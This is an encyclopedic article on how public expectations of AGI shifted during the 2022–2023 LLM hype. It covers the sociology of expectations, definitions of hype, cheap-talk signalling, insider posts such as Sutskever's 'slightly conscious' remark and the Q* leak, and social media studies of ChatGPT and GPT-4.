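# Hype around large language models in 2022–2023 and expectations of imminent superintelligence

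## What hype is and how expectations about technology are studied

Between early 2022 and the end of 2023, many researchers, forecasters and members of the public came to expect artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human ability much sooner than they had before. This change centred on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. The chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is built on such models. LLMs improved a great deal in those two years, and the people who built, sold, studied and feared them talked about them constantly. Engineers posted hints about unreleased systems, companies published plans for a world with superintelligence, and thousands of people signed open letters. Critics described much of this talk as hype. It is hard to establish whether the talk or the models changed people's expectations, and whether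 those expectations were wrong is a separate question.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can, but usage varies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would exclude an AI that gives brilliant advice but needs constant supervision. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, often given as a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2040. People who agree on what language models can do may still give different timelines because they define AGI differently.

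### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future affect money, careers, policy and the technology itself. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Its researchers study a forecast's effects in the present before asking whether it comes true. Brown and Michael (2003) observe in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown its practical value but it still needs continued investment.

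The field's best-known mechanism comes from *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), which argued that promises turn into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the process as a cycle. First, someone presents a technical possibility as promising, usually in vague terms. Funders or firms accept that it is worth pursuing and ask for something more specific, such as a function or a performance target. The target comes with a budget and a research project, a "protected space" in which people can work before they have results to show. From then on, the promise also constrains people who did not make it. An engineer who misses the target has fallen behind, and a rival who doubts the whole idea still has to respond because others are acting on it. As results come in, promoters revise the promise and the cycle starts again. The gap between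 the promise and the working technology may narrow after several rounds, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

One of van Lente's cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, developed a system, and in 1986 Japan proposed it as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers responded with their own subsidised programme, and the American regulator set up a committee to compare rival designs. High-definition television had become something an industrial power had to have, well before viewers had shown they would pay for it. Europe gave up its standard in 1993, after digital transmission had overtaken it.

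A statement about the future is performative if it helps to bring about, or to prevent, what it describes. The promise of high-definition television led to new laboratories, committees and budgets, though not to the system that Europe's planners had described. A prediction that AGI is near can attract money and engineers that bring it nearer, and a warning can lead governments to slow its development. A prediction can therefore come true even if it was not well founded when it was made.

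Borup and Konrad also describe hype–disappointment cycles, in which expectations grow, lose their power to coordinate people more or less suddenly, and sometimes grow again in the same or an altered form. The research firm Gartner draws a similar pattern as a curve called the hype cycle, though critics doubt that most technologies follow it. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos objects to describing AI's history as a series of summers and winters. Technical work continued through the winters, and in Galanos's account hype moves from one social group to another instead of fading.

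Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than specialists could deliver, and many admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. The sample is small and predates ChatGPT, but the admissions are probably true, since people rarely admit to exaggerating when they haven't.

### Competing definitions of hype

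In everyday speech, calling something "hype" is a criticism, and scholars disagree about how much of that criticism belongs in the definition. *Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012), which draws mainly on popular music and entertainment, defines it as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" that results in "a crisis of value". The crisis comes when the product cannot deliver what the promotion led people to expect. By this definition, nobody can be sure that something is hype until the crisis arrives, so an observer in March 2023 could not have used it to tell which of the claims then circulating were hype. A promise that its maker later kept would not count as hype, even if little evidence supported it at the start.

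In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became an object of hype, Bareis (2026) adapts Powers's definition. Bareis removes the crisis, arguing that someone always profits from hype, even after it subsides. The new definition instead includes the emotional staging of a promise and the judgment that the promise is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Anyone who classes the talk about ChatGPT as hype in this sense has therefore already judged the promise implausible, and cannot cite the classification as evidence that it was.

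Bareis's own argument fits poorly with the word "implausible". Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, Bareis holds that promoters of hype are less often lying than indifferent to whether what they say is true, and that tests of evidence and plausibility therefore miss the phenomenon. But a speaker who does not care about the truth may still say something true, so a critic has to show separately, from the claim and the evidence for it, that the claim is implausible.

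Other researchers try to define hype without judging whether it is justified. Peter Vasterman, whose 2005 work Powers reviews, defines a "media-hype" as a wave of news that one event sets off and that the media then enlarge through their own coverage. Vasterman declines to condemn such waves in advance, since one can identify a panic without proving that it was unwarranted. Powers replies that researchers cannot identify hype without making value judgements. Markelius, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, define AI hype as "a trending global fixation and prioritisation" of AI technologies, ideas and investments, and set aside the question of whether it is out of proportion. Yet they later make that judgement themselves, arguing that its mechanisms stretch far beyond what the technology can do. A neutral definition makes hype easier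 to measure, for instance by counting articles or investments, but such counts cannot distinguish a real breakthrough from a fraud that attracts equal attention.

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) offers a definition of AI hype that can be applied to individual claims: any claim about performance or capability that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. Experimental support means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original setting, described no more broadly than the results justify. A high score on a multiple-choice test, for example, does not demonstrate that a model understands language. Predictions that AGI will arrive by 2030 would fail this strict standard, as would predictions that it will not, because no experiment could establish either.

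A more forgiving definition suits forecasts better, in which hype is the circulation of promises or warnings that claim more than the evidence of the time supports. The definition includes warnings because critics, like advertisers, can exaggerate what a technology can do. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this criti-hype, criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and presents them as dangers.

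The phrase "of the time" also matters, because claims should be judged by the evidence available when they were made. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving almost "a solved problem" in 2015, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". Neither had the evidence to support his claim. Yet by 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, which also counts against the critics who had concluded in 2022 that self-driving cars were going nowhere.

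### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most people who read about LLMs in 2022 and 2023 could not inspect the evidence themselves. An employee who hints at an unreleased model knows more about it than readers do and may profit from their excitement. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, and listeners have to judge such a message by the sender's motives.

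Suppose that readers see a 20% chance that a laboratory has made a breakthrough, and that an employee then posts that something astonishing is coming. Employees with a breakthrough would post this 90% of the time. If employees without one would post it only 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

Now suppose that employees without a breakthrough also gain from excitement, and would post the same words 60% of the time. The post then raises the probability of a breakthrough only from 20% to 27%. If they would post 90% of the time, it stays at 20%. In the 60% case, a reader who assumes the employee has nothing to gain would put the probability at 69% instead of 27%, a 42-point error that comes entirely from misjudging the employee's incentives.

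Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender with a stake in the outcome can convey when listeners understand the motive. In their standard example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the listener to settle on a figure higher than the truth by an amount b. The sender cannot credibly report an exact figure, because listeners would expect it to be inflated. The sender can only indicate which of a few broad ranges contains the truth. There can be at most N ranges, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, there can be up to three: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The highest range is the widest, so the most enthusiastic message is also the least precise. When b is 0.25 or more, the message conveys no information.

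People who exaggerate can lose credibility if an exact claim proves false. Loose vocabulary reduces that risk. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that AI terms such as "reasoning" and "alignment" have a rich everyday sense and a narrow technical one. A speaker can benefit from the first and retreat to the second when someone objects, in their account without necessarily intending to deceive. People who predict "AGI" without defining it can retreat in the same way.

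A costly signal is a message that is credible because the sender would lose by sending it if it were false. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which showed that a degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided that able people can earn it more easily. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be a public commitment that costs $10 million. Suppose public belief in a breakthrough is worth $30 million to a laboratory that has one, but only $6 million to a laboratory that does not, because it will soon disappoint its customers. Only the first will pay, so an observer who sees the payment can go from 20% confidence to near certainty that the laboratory believes its own claim, although its managers may still have misread their results.

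### Separating the signal from the capability

A person's timeline may have shortened because of a signal, because of the capability that the signal reported, or because both came in the same weeks. The earlier example shows why we can't tell these apart from the outcome alone. A reader who starts at 20%, sees the employee's post, tries the new model, and ends up at 75% has moved from odds of 1:4 to 3:1, a factor of 12. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence, so the factors for the post and the model must multiply to 12. A wary reader would have given the post a factor of 1.5 and the model 8, while a credulous reader could have given the post 9 and the model about 1.33. A survey before and after would record the same change for both.

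The pieces of evidence were also not independent. People wrote about the models because they were capable, and other people tried the models after reading about them. Someone who has used a model for a week learns little more from an essay that calls it impressive.

A randomised experiment would most cleanly separate the effect of a signal, such as an open letter, from the effect of new evidence, such as a new model's performance. Researchers would assign some people to read an open letter, some to use a new model, some to do both and some to do neither, and then ask them all when they expect superintelligence. Without such an experiment, the next best method is an event study, which compares prices or forecasts shortly before and after a dated event. It is most informative when the event contains only a signal or only new evidence. An open letter, for example, reports no new experimental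 result. If forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's probability forecasts on defined questions, jumped on the day of a letter but had not moved when the latest model came out, the signal would be the better explanation. The window has to be narrow because these events can occur close together. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the best-known paper praising it and the best-known letter of alarm are both dated 22 March.

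Comparing people with different exposure to the models can also help show what changed their forecasts. If people who used the models every day kept their timelines while those who only read about them shortened theirs, the reading probably caused the change. A shift based on a rumour should also fade once the rumour proves false, although investment attracted by the rumour may have funded real progress in the meantime. Forecasters' own explanations are the easiest evidence to collect, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds.

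Even a clear answer would not establish whether the new belief was right, since a worthless rumour can lead someone to a correct timeline. Eight of the nineteen events below fall in the eleven weeks between 14 March and 30 May 2023, which leaves few periods in which an event study could isolate the effect of a single event.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2022 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posts that today's large neural networks may be "slightly conscious" |
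| May 2022 | Nando de Freitas of the laboratory DeepMind posts that "the game is over" and that what remains is a matter of scale |
| 11 June 2022 | The *Washington Post* reports the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's belief that the chatbot LaMDA is sentient |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches a chatbot in its search engine, Bing |
| 16 February 2023 | The *New York Times* publishes Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with the Bing chatbot |
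| 24 February 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publishes "Planning for AGI and beyond" |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Microsoft researchers post a paper that finds "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter for a six-month pause, which the press reports a week later |
| 26 March 2023 | Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation |
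| 1 May 2023 | The *New York Times* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has left Google and warns of AI's dangers |
| 4 May 2023 | The newsletter SemiAnalysis publishes a leaked Google memo, "We Have No Moat" |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders publish "Governance of superintelligence" |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
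| 14 June 2023 | The consultancy McKinsey publishes its estimate of generative AI's economic potential |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces a "superalignment" team with a four-year goal |
| 16 August 2023 | Gartner places generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle |
| 22 November 2023 | Reuters reports that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery, days after the board dismissed Altman |

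## Posts and leaks from AI company insiders, 2022–2023

In the ten months before ChatGPT's release, employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google made startling public claims about what large neural networks already were or would soon become. After the release, Sam Altman posted twice on social media about the arrival of AGI, the second time as a joke. In November 2023, a leak from OpenAI suggested that its researchers had found something that frightened them.

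### Sutskever's "slightly conscious" post

On 9 February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a one-sentence Twitter post that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He did not define "conscious", name a network or say what had prompted the thought. He did not mention AGI either, but a reader who thought machines were already becoming conscious might well expect it soon.

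The technology site Futurism reported the post within a day. In *It may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious* (2022), the site acknowledged that Sutskever might have been joking, but thought it conceivable that a researcher in his position was "already looking downrange", which would mean he had seen something other people had not.

Other researchers objected at once. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered "Nope" and added that consciousness would probably need an architecture that no current network had, in a reply reprinted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London replied that, in the same sense, it may be that "a large field of wheat is slightly pasta". Futurism covered the objections in a second story, Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*, which quoted Toby Walsh,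 an AI researcher in Sydney. Walsh complained that after each such comment it takes months to bring the conversation back to realistic risks. The technology critic Jürgen Geuter suspected that the claim was a sales pitch. Futurism ran a third story when Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT, said that the ridicule disappointed him.

Nine days after the post, Cuthbertson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence may already be 'slightly conscious', AI scientists warn*, wrote in the *Independent* that Besiroglu had joined Sutskever in "warning" that some AI might have a limited form of sentience, but neither man had warned of anything. Besiroglu had drawn a line across a chart of well-known models, in what he called a tongue-in-cheek exercise, and put OpenAI's GPT-3 on the "maybe slightly conscious" side. He also said he was not sure that any of the models was conscious. Altman defended his colleague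 but wrote that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would "very, very likely not be conscious in any way we use that word". The public would not see GPT-4 for another thirteen months.

Sutskever explained himself in MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* (October 2023), saying that he had not been trolling. He compared a language model to a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary brain that random fluctuations in the universe bring into existence for a moment. He thought something might be there while the network is running and vanish when the conversation ends, but he did not know for sure. This is philosophical speculation that anyone who had used GPT-3 could have made, and it did not depend on an unpublished result.

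Mind Matters' *So AI is “Slightly Conscious” Now?* (2023) reported that Sutskever had made the claim in his original post "this week", although the post was twenty months old. It also quoted the post without the words "it may be".

### De Freitas and "The Game is Over"

On 12 May 2022 DeepMind, Google's sister company, published a paper on Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. A columnist at The Next Web wrote that Gato made him fear that people would never achieve AGI. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind and one of Gato's creators, replied on 14 May: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the rest of the post, he wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer and more efficient, with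 better memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". Later in the thread he wrote that solving these problems would deliver AGI.

Unlike Sutskever, de Freitas could point to published evidence. The Gato paper compared three sizes of the network and found that larger versions learned more from the same amount of data. But the largest had about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Results from three such small networks were weak evidence for a conclusion about AGI. De Freitas gave no date, and he answered "Far still" when someone asked how far Gato was from passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation.

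The Next Web's columnist still wrote up de Freitas's reply as a sign that humanity was "apparently on the verge" of solving AGI "within our lifetimes". The first phrase suggests a few years and the second several decades, but de Freitas had given neither timeframe.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded the same weekend in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022). He read the thread as stating the beliefs of a field that had stopped caring about human cognition, though he allowed that de Freitas might have worded it to provoke. LeCun responded that larger models help but that some basic concepts were still missing, as The Decoder reported in *General AI through scaling* (2022). Marcus later said that the post gave rise to his newsletter and that de Freitas never replied to his criticisms.

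Marcus was still quoting the post in Fortune (2025) to show how sure de Freitas had been that more data and more chips would be enough. He ended the quotation with "[etc]" just before the items on memory and data, which made de Freitas's position broader than the one Marcus attacked. Later events partly supported both of them. Models did improve as they grew, but one of the largest gains in 2024 came from OpenAI's o1, which the company trained to reason at length before answering. This was also a form of scaling, but one that de Freitas's list had not mentioned. OpenAI's Noam Brown called o1 "a new scaling paradigm", according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

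### Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the unreleased chatbot LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory output when he came to believe that it was a person. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient, and after they rejected it he took the matter outside the company. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. The *Washington Post* published his story on 11 June, and Lemoine posted a long transcript online the same day.

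Lemoine's evidence was the transcript, and it was weak. Early on, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. Language models learn to continue a conversation plausibly, which often means agreeing. When the *Post*'s reporter asked the chatbot whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person, but the same explanation fits his own transcript equally well.

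Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed the matter and told Lemoine that nothing supported his claim and that there was "lots of evidence against it". The company fired him in July. The philosopher David Chalmers quoted the statement in Boston Review. He recalled that the claim had met widespread disbelief, but said it made him curious about what would count as evidence for or against consciousness in a language model. He put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10%.

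Lemoine lost his job over his claim that Google's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, which makes it hard to doubt his sincerity. He could still have misread the transcripts, and his colleagues, who had access to the same chatbot, concluded that it was not sentient.

The story spread from the newspaper to Twitter over a weekend, then to the trade press. By Monday, five months before ChatGPT's release, VentureBeat was asking whether "we reached peak AI hype". Later that year *The Black Box Awakens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, included Sutskever's post in a round-up of supposed "sightings" of machine sentience. Sutskever had not reported observing anything, but a reader could easily take the items on such a list for separate observations that supported one another.

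### Musk, Altman and the first days of ChatGPT

On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that the chatbot was "scary good" and that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI." Altman replied that he agreed, if Musk meant an AI that posed something like a huge cybersecurity risk. He added that "we could get to real AGI in the next decade" and that the risk should be taken extremely seriously.

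Altman's sentence has a time limit, which makes it more definite than anything Sutskever or de Freitas had posted. It is still hard to test, because "could" fits a probability of 10% as well as 90%, and Altman did not say what would count as real AGI.

Musk and Altman also had different information. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but left its board in 2018, and he was praising a free product that his readers could try. That same weekend he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, and three months later he founded a rival, xAI, so he was hardly promoting the company. Altman did have private information. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, so readers who suspected that he had seen something better than ChatGPT were right.

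Few people disputed the exchange directly, and most of the counter-evidence came from users who posted ChatGPT's mistakes. A week later, Altman himself wrote that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness", and that OpenAI had much work to do on "robustness and truthfulness".

This caution seems to have spread widely. Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, collected 4.25 million English-language tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" and listed frequent phrases for each week, counting retweets. Their list for 5–11 December includes "misleading impression" and "robustness and truthfulness", which almost certainly come from Altman's post and are good evidence that many users passed on his warning against overconfidence. The previous week's list has nothing recognisable from Musk's post, but this proves little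 because the lists are short and the researchers sorted phrases by tone.

OpenAI insiders had low expectations for ChatGPT and did not talk it up before its release. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that he had not known whether it was any good and had feared people would find it boring.

### "Achieved internally" and Q*

In September 2023 an anonymous account on X (formerly Twitter), whose followers credited it with good guesses about earlier releases, claimed that AGI "has been achieved internally" at OpenAI. On 26 September Altman wrote the same words on r/singularity, a Reddit forum whose members discuss the arrival of superhuman AI. Some members took him seriously, but he soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a reddit comment".

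On 16 November 2023, Altman told an audience at an international summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when his colleagues pushed back "the veil of ignorance", the fourth such time in OpenAI's history. The board dismissed him the next day, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid". Mollman (2023) called the phrase somewhat cryptic in *Fortune*, and people began to speculate about what he had concealed.

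On 22 November Reuters reported a possible reason for the dismissal. Citing two unnamed people, it said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI. One source said the new model could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild, which made researchers optimistic about what would follow. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

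OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems in a standard test of school mathematics, so solving such problems was not remarkable in itself. The excitement made sense only if Q* used a method that would keep improving, and the report on Q* gave outsiders no way to judge whether it did.

A person familiar with the matter soon disputed this account, telling the *Verge* that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. LeCun urged people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*, which he guessed was an attempt at the kind of planning every leading laboratory was pursuing. Altman, by then back in his job, called the story an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss it. He did not deny the report, and his response probably encouraged people who believed it.

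In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review of Altman's firing, which found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Q* did exist, however. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September it became o1. The leak had therefore pointed to a real and important line of research, but its sensational claim that a dangerous discovery had led to the firing was probably false.

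In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) studied posts on X and LinkedIn about Altman's firing and rehiring. Users wrote about Altman, but they also used the management dispute to argue about AI's future, raising a wide range of promises and dangers.

### How an ambiguous post becomes news

Sutskever's post suggests how an insider's sentence can raise expectations. A senior figure makes a short, ambiguous claim, and readers take the stronger meaning because they suppose the speaker has seen something they have not. Reporters put the claim in a headline. Experts object, and coverage of their objections repeats the claim to people who had missed it. Eventually somebody qualifies the claim, but fewer people see the qualification than saw the original.

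Ambiguity helped the posts by Sutskever and de Freitas attract attention, because readers could decide for themselves what "slightly conscious" meant or which game was over. Lemoine's claim was not ambiguous, but it still made news worldwide. He said plainly that a specific system was sentient and published thousands of words in support.

The assumption that these statements relied on private knowledge was usually mistaken. Sutskever's argument needed no inside information, and de Freitas's evidence was in a public paper. Musk was no longer an insider. Lemoine had private access, but so did the colleagues who disagreed with him. Insiders knew of an unreleased advance that mattered in only two cases, the Q* leak and Altman's remark about the next decade, and readers at the time had no good way to tell these from the rest.

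Press coverage sometimes came before the social media posts. De Freitas was replying to a published column, and the Lemoine and Q* stories reached social media from newsrooms. Musk, who owned Twitter and had more than 100 million followers there, could reach a large audience without a reporter. Bareis argues that no promoter can create hype alone, and that journalists and users who pass a claim on are collaborators. That fits these cases better than a fixed sequence, because journalists and users could get involved at any point, and with Q* they may have supplied most of the story.

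The evidence that rebuttals spread the original claim comes mainly from Sutskever's case. *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* (2022), an editorial that Last Week in AI published about a week after the post, listed headlines such as "Researchers respond furiously" and concluded that the debate had helped amplify the tweet. This is probably right, since Futurism published three stories about that one sentence. But the editorial also noted that most of the articles quoted the critics, so people who learned of the claim this way usually learned that experts rejected it. Marcus's newsletter cited de Freitas's sentence for years as an example of overconfidence. Rebuttals like these exposed more people to the claims but did not necessarily lead more people to believe them.

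The last step of the expected pattern, a retraction that few people notice, fits these cases worst. Sutskever repeated his view when a journalist asked about it, Lemoine stood by his, and de Freitas took nothing back. Altman added his correction to the Reddit comment itself, and news outlets that reported the joke generally reported the correction too. His December 2022 warning about ChatGPT was among the most repeated phrases of its week. Only Q* follows the pattern, since the law firm's finding came more than three months after the Reuters report, in a company summary that surely had a much smaller audience.

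### Altman's correction of January 2025

In January 2025, OpenAI tried to stop a rumour early after some of its employees posted excited hints on X and fans concluded that the company had secretly built AGI. Nolan reported that the independent writer Gwern Branwen explained the employees' mood by arguing that OpenAI's reasoning models could produce training data for their successors, so the company might have "broken out" into a process in which AI improves itself. Branwen was inferring what the employees privately knew from the tone of their posts, but he also had firmer evidence, since OpenAI had announced in December that its new model, o3, was a large improvement on earlier ones.

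Brown, the OpenAI researcher, responded first. He complained of "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told followers to cut their expectations "100x" but promised some "cool stuff".

This correction was much better than any in 2022 or 2023. Altman, the chief executive, made it within days on the platform where the rumour had spread, and part of it was specific enough to check a month later. It also dampened excitement about OpenAI, which makes it more believable than a boast would have been. Yet he had helped create the expectations he was now lowering. Earlier that month he had written on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and he did not withdraw that. The two statements are compatible, since a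 company can know how to build something before it has built it, but a reader who had seen only the blog post could easily have expected AGI within months.

### What studies of Twitter and Reddit measured

Researchers have studied millions of posts from this period, but they mostly recorded what people talked about and whether they sounded positive or negative. Hardly any researchers asked when users expected AGI. Tone is a poor guide to this, because an angry reply to Musk could come from someone who expects AGI next year or from someone who thinks it impossible.

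*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) comes closest to a study of how people respond to technology leaders. Its researchers gathered tweets about ChatGPT from its release to 28 March 2023, when the press reported that Musk had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI training. They looked for the most influential accounts, then followed the conversations around Musk and Altman. They used sentiment analysis and network analysis, which maps who interacts with whom. These methods can show whom people were talking to and in what mood, but not whether anyone changed their prediction of when superintelligence would arrive.

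In *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, Hara, Kim and colleagues examined public replies to experts' posts about generative AI. They counted users as experts if their profiles included the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor". They found 50,487 such posts from November 2022 to June 2023 and 36,315 replies, which dealt mostly with how well the systems worked and how to use them. Few of these experts were prominent company figures, so the result is of little use for judging responses to a post by Altman, but it does suggest that ordinary users were more interested in the current systems than in those of the distant future.

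*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sorted 33,912 Reddit comments about AI by topic. The largest topic, with 1,488 comments, was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, and more of those comments were negative than positive. A fifth of all the comments came from r/singularity, the forum where Altman would make his joke a few months later. People there were discussing the question that Sutskever and Lemoine had raised, although they might have done so without either man, since a chatbot that talks like a person prompts the same question. The sentiment scores are rough because ChatGPT labelled the comments. In a check against 200 comments that people had labelled, it scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

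The average opinion in an online discussion can change even when no individual's opinion does. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users from the two months after ChatGPT's release. The conversation became more critical, mainly because sceptics joined it late, while early enthusiasts largely kept their opinions. If 1,000 early users are 70% positive and 1,000 newcomers are 40% positive, the average falls from 70% to 55% without anyone changing their mind. Similarly, if people who already expected AGI soon began to post more often, the timelines posted on a forum could become shorter on average even though nobody had revised their estimate.

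Insiders' hints do not seem to have driven the busiest days on Twitter either. Ng and Chow identified the six largest peaks in tweets about ChatGPT between December 2022 and March 2023, and none was about a prediction of AGI. The first came when the chatbot passed a million users, a milestone Altman had announced himself. The others concerned practical uses, schoolwork, bias, moral puzzles that people put to the chatbot, and whether it merely reflected what humans had written. Ng and Chow's data covers only one of the insider episodes, the exchange between Musk and Altman, which evidently did not dominate the conversation at the time.

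Sutskever thought that using ChatGPT had changed minds more than anything said about it. He told MIT Technology Review that "AGI stopped being a dirty word" among machine-learning researchers, and when asked when that changed, he answered, "It happened because of ChatGPT". The interviewer added that OpenAI's scientists had been feeding hopes for AGI with blog posts and speaking tours. Sutskever had an obvious interest in crediting his company's product, and he was describing researchers, who could judge a model better than most people. But ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, and they could see for themselves what a language model could do without relying on insiders.

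## GPT-4 and the "Sparks of AGI" paper

For months before OpenAI released GPT-4, its next model after ChatGPT, outsiders had only rumours about it. The most popular rumour was about its size.

### The 100-trillion rumour

Charts that spread on social media around the start of 2023 showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle labelled GPT-4. The dot represented 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network multiplies its inputs by, and the circle represented 100 trillion. One viral post, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, gave the same figures and said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy".

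The figure of 100 trillion parameters impressed people because GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and wrote far better. A model 571 times larger than GPT-3 seemed likely to be extraordinary. The human brain is also commonly estimated to have 100 trillion connections between neurons, although a connection does much more than multiply by a number.

Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, had given *Wired* the same figure of 100 trillion parameters in August 2021, citing conversations with OpenAI. A month later Altman hinted that GPT-4 would differ from GPT-3 more in efficiency and data quality than in size. The rumour became less plausible still in 2022, when DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the best use of computing power was to train on about 20 fragments of text for each parameter. At that ratio, a network of the rumoured size would need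 2,000 trillion fragments, more than 1,400 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Altman called the figure "complete bullshit" in an interview in San Francisco in January 2023. He also said that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected an actual AGI and OpenAI did not have one. Fortune (2023) repeated these remarks when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 five months before the interview, so Altman was in a position to know. He also had a reason to lower expectations, since customers who expect less are easier to please. He did not give the real number, which would have ended the rumour.

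### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but still did not disclose how many parameters it had. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method and how the data was assembled. In July the newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the rumoured figure.

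In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus objected that without these details nobody could explain the model's successes or predict where it would fail. He called the release a giant step for hype, though not necessarily for science.

Most of what OpenAI published about GPT-4 was test results. The model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of human test takers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had scored at about the 10th. GPT-4 also reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test, and it answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

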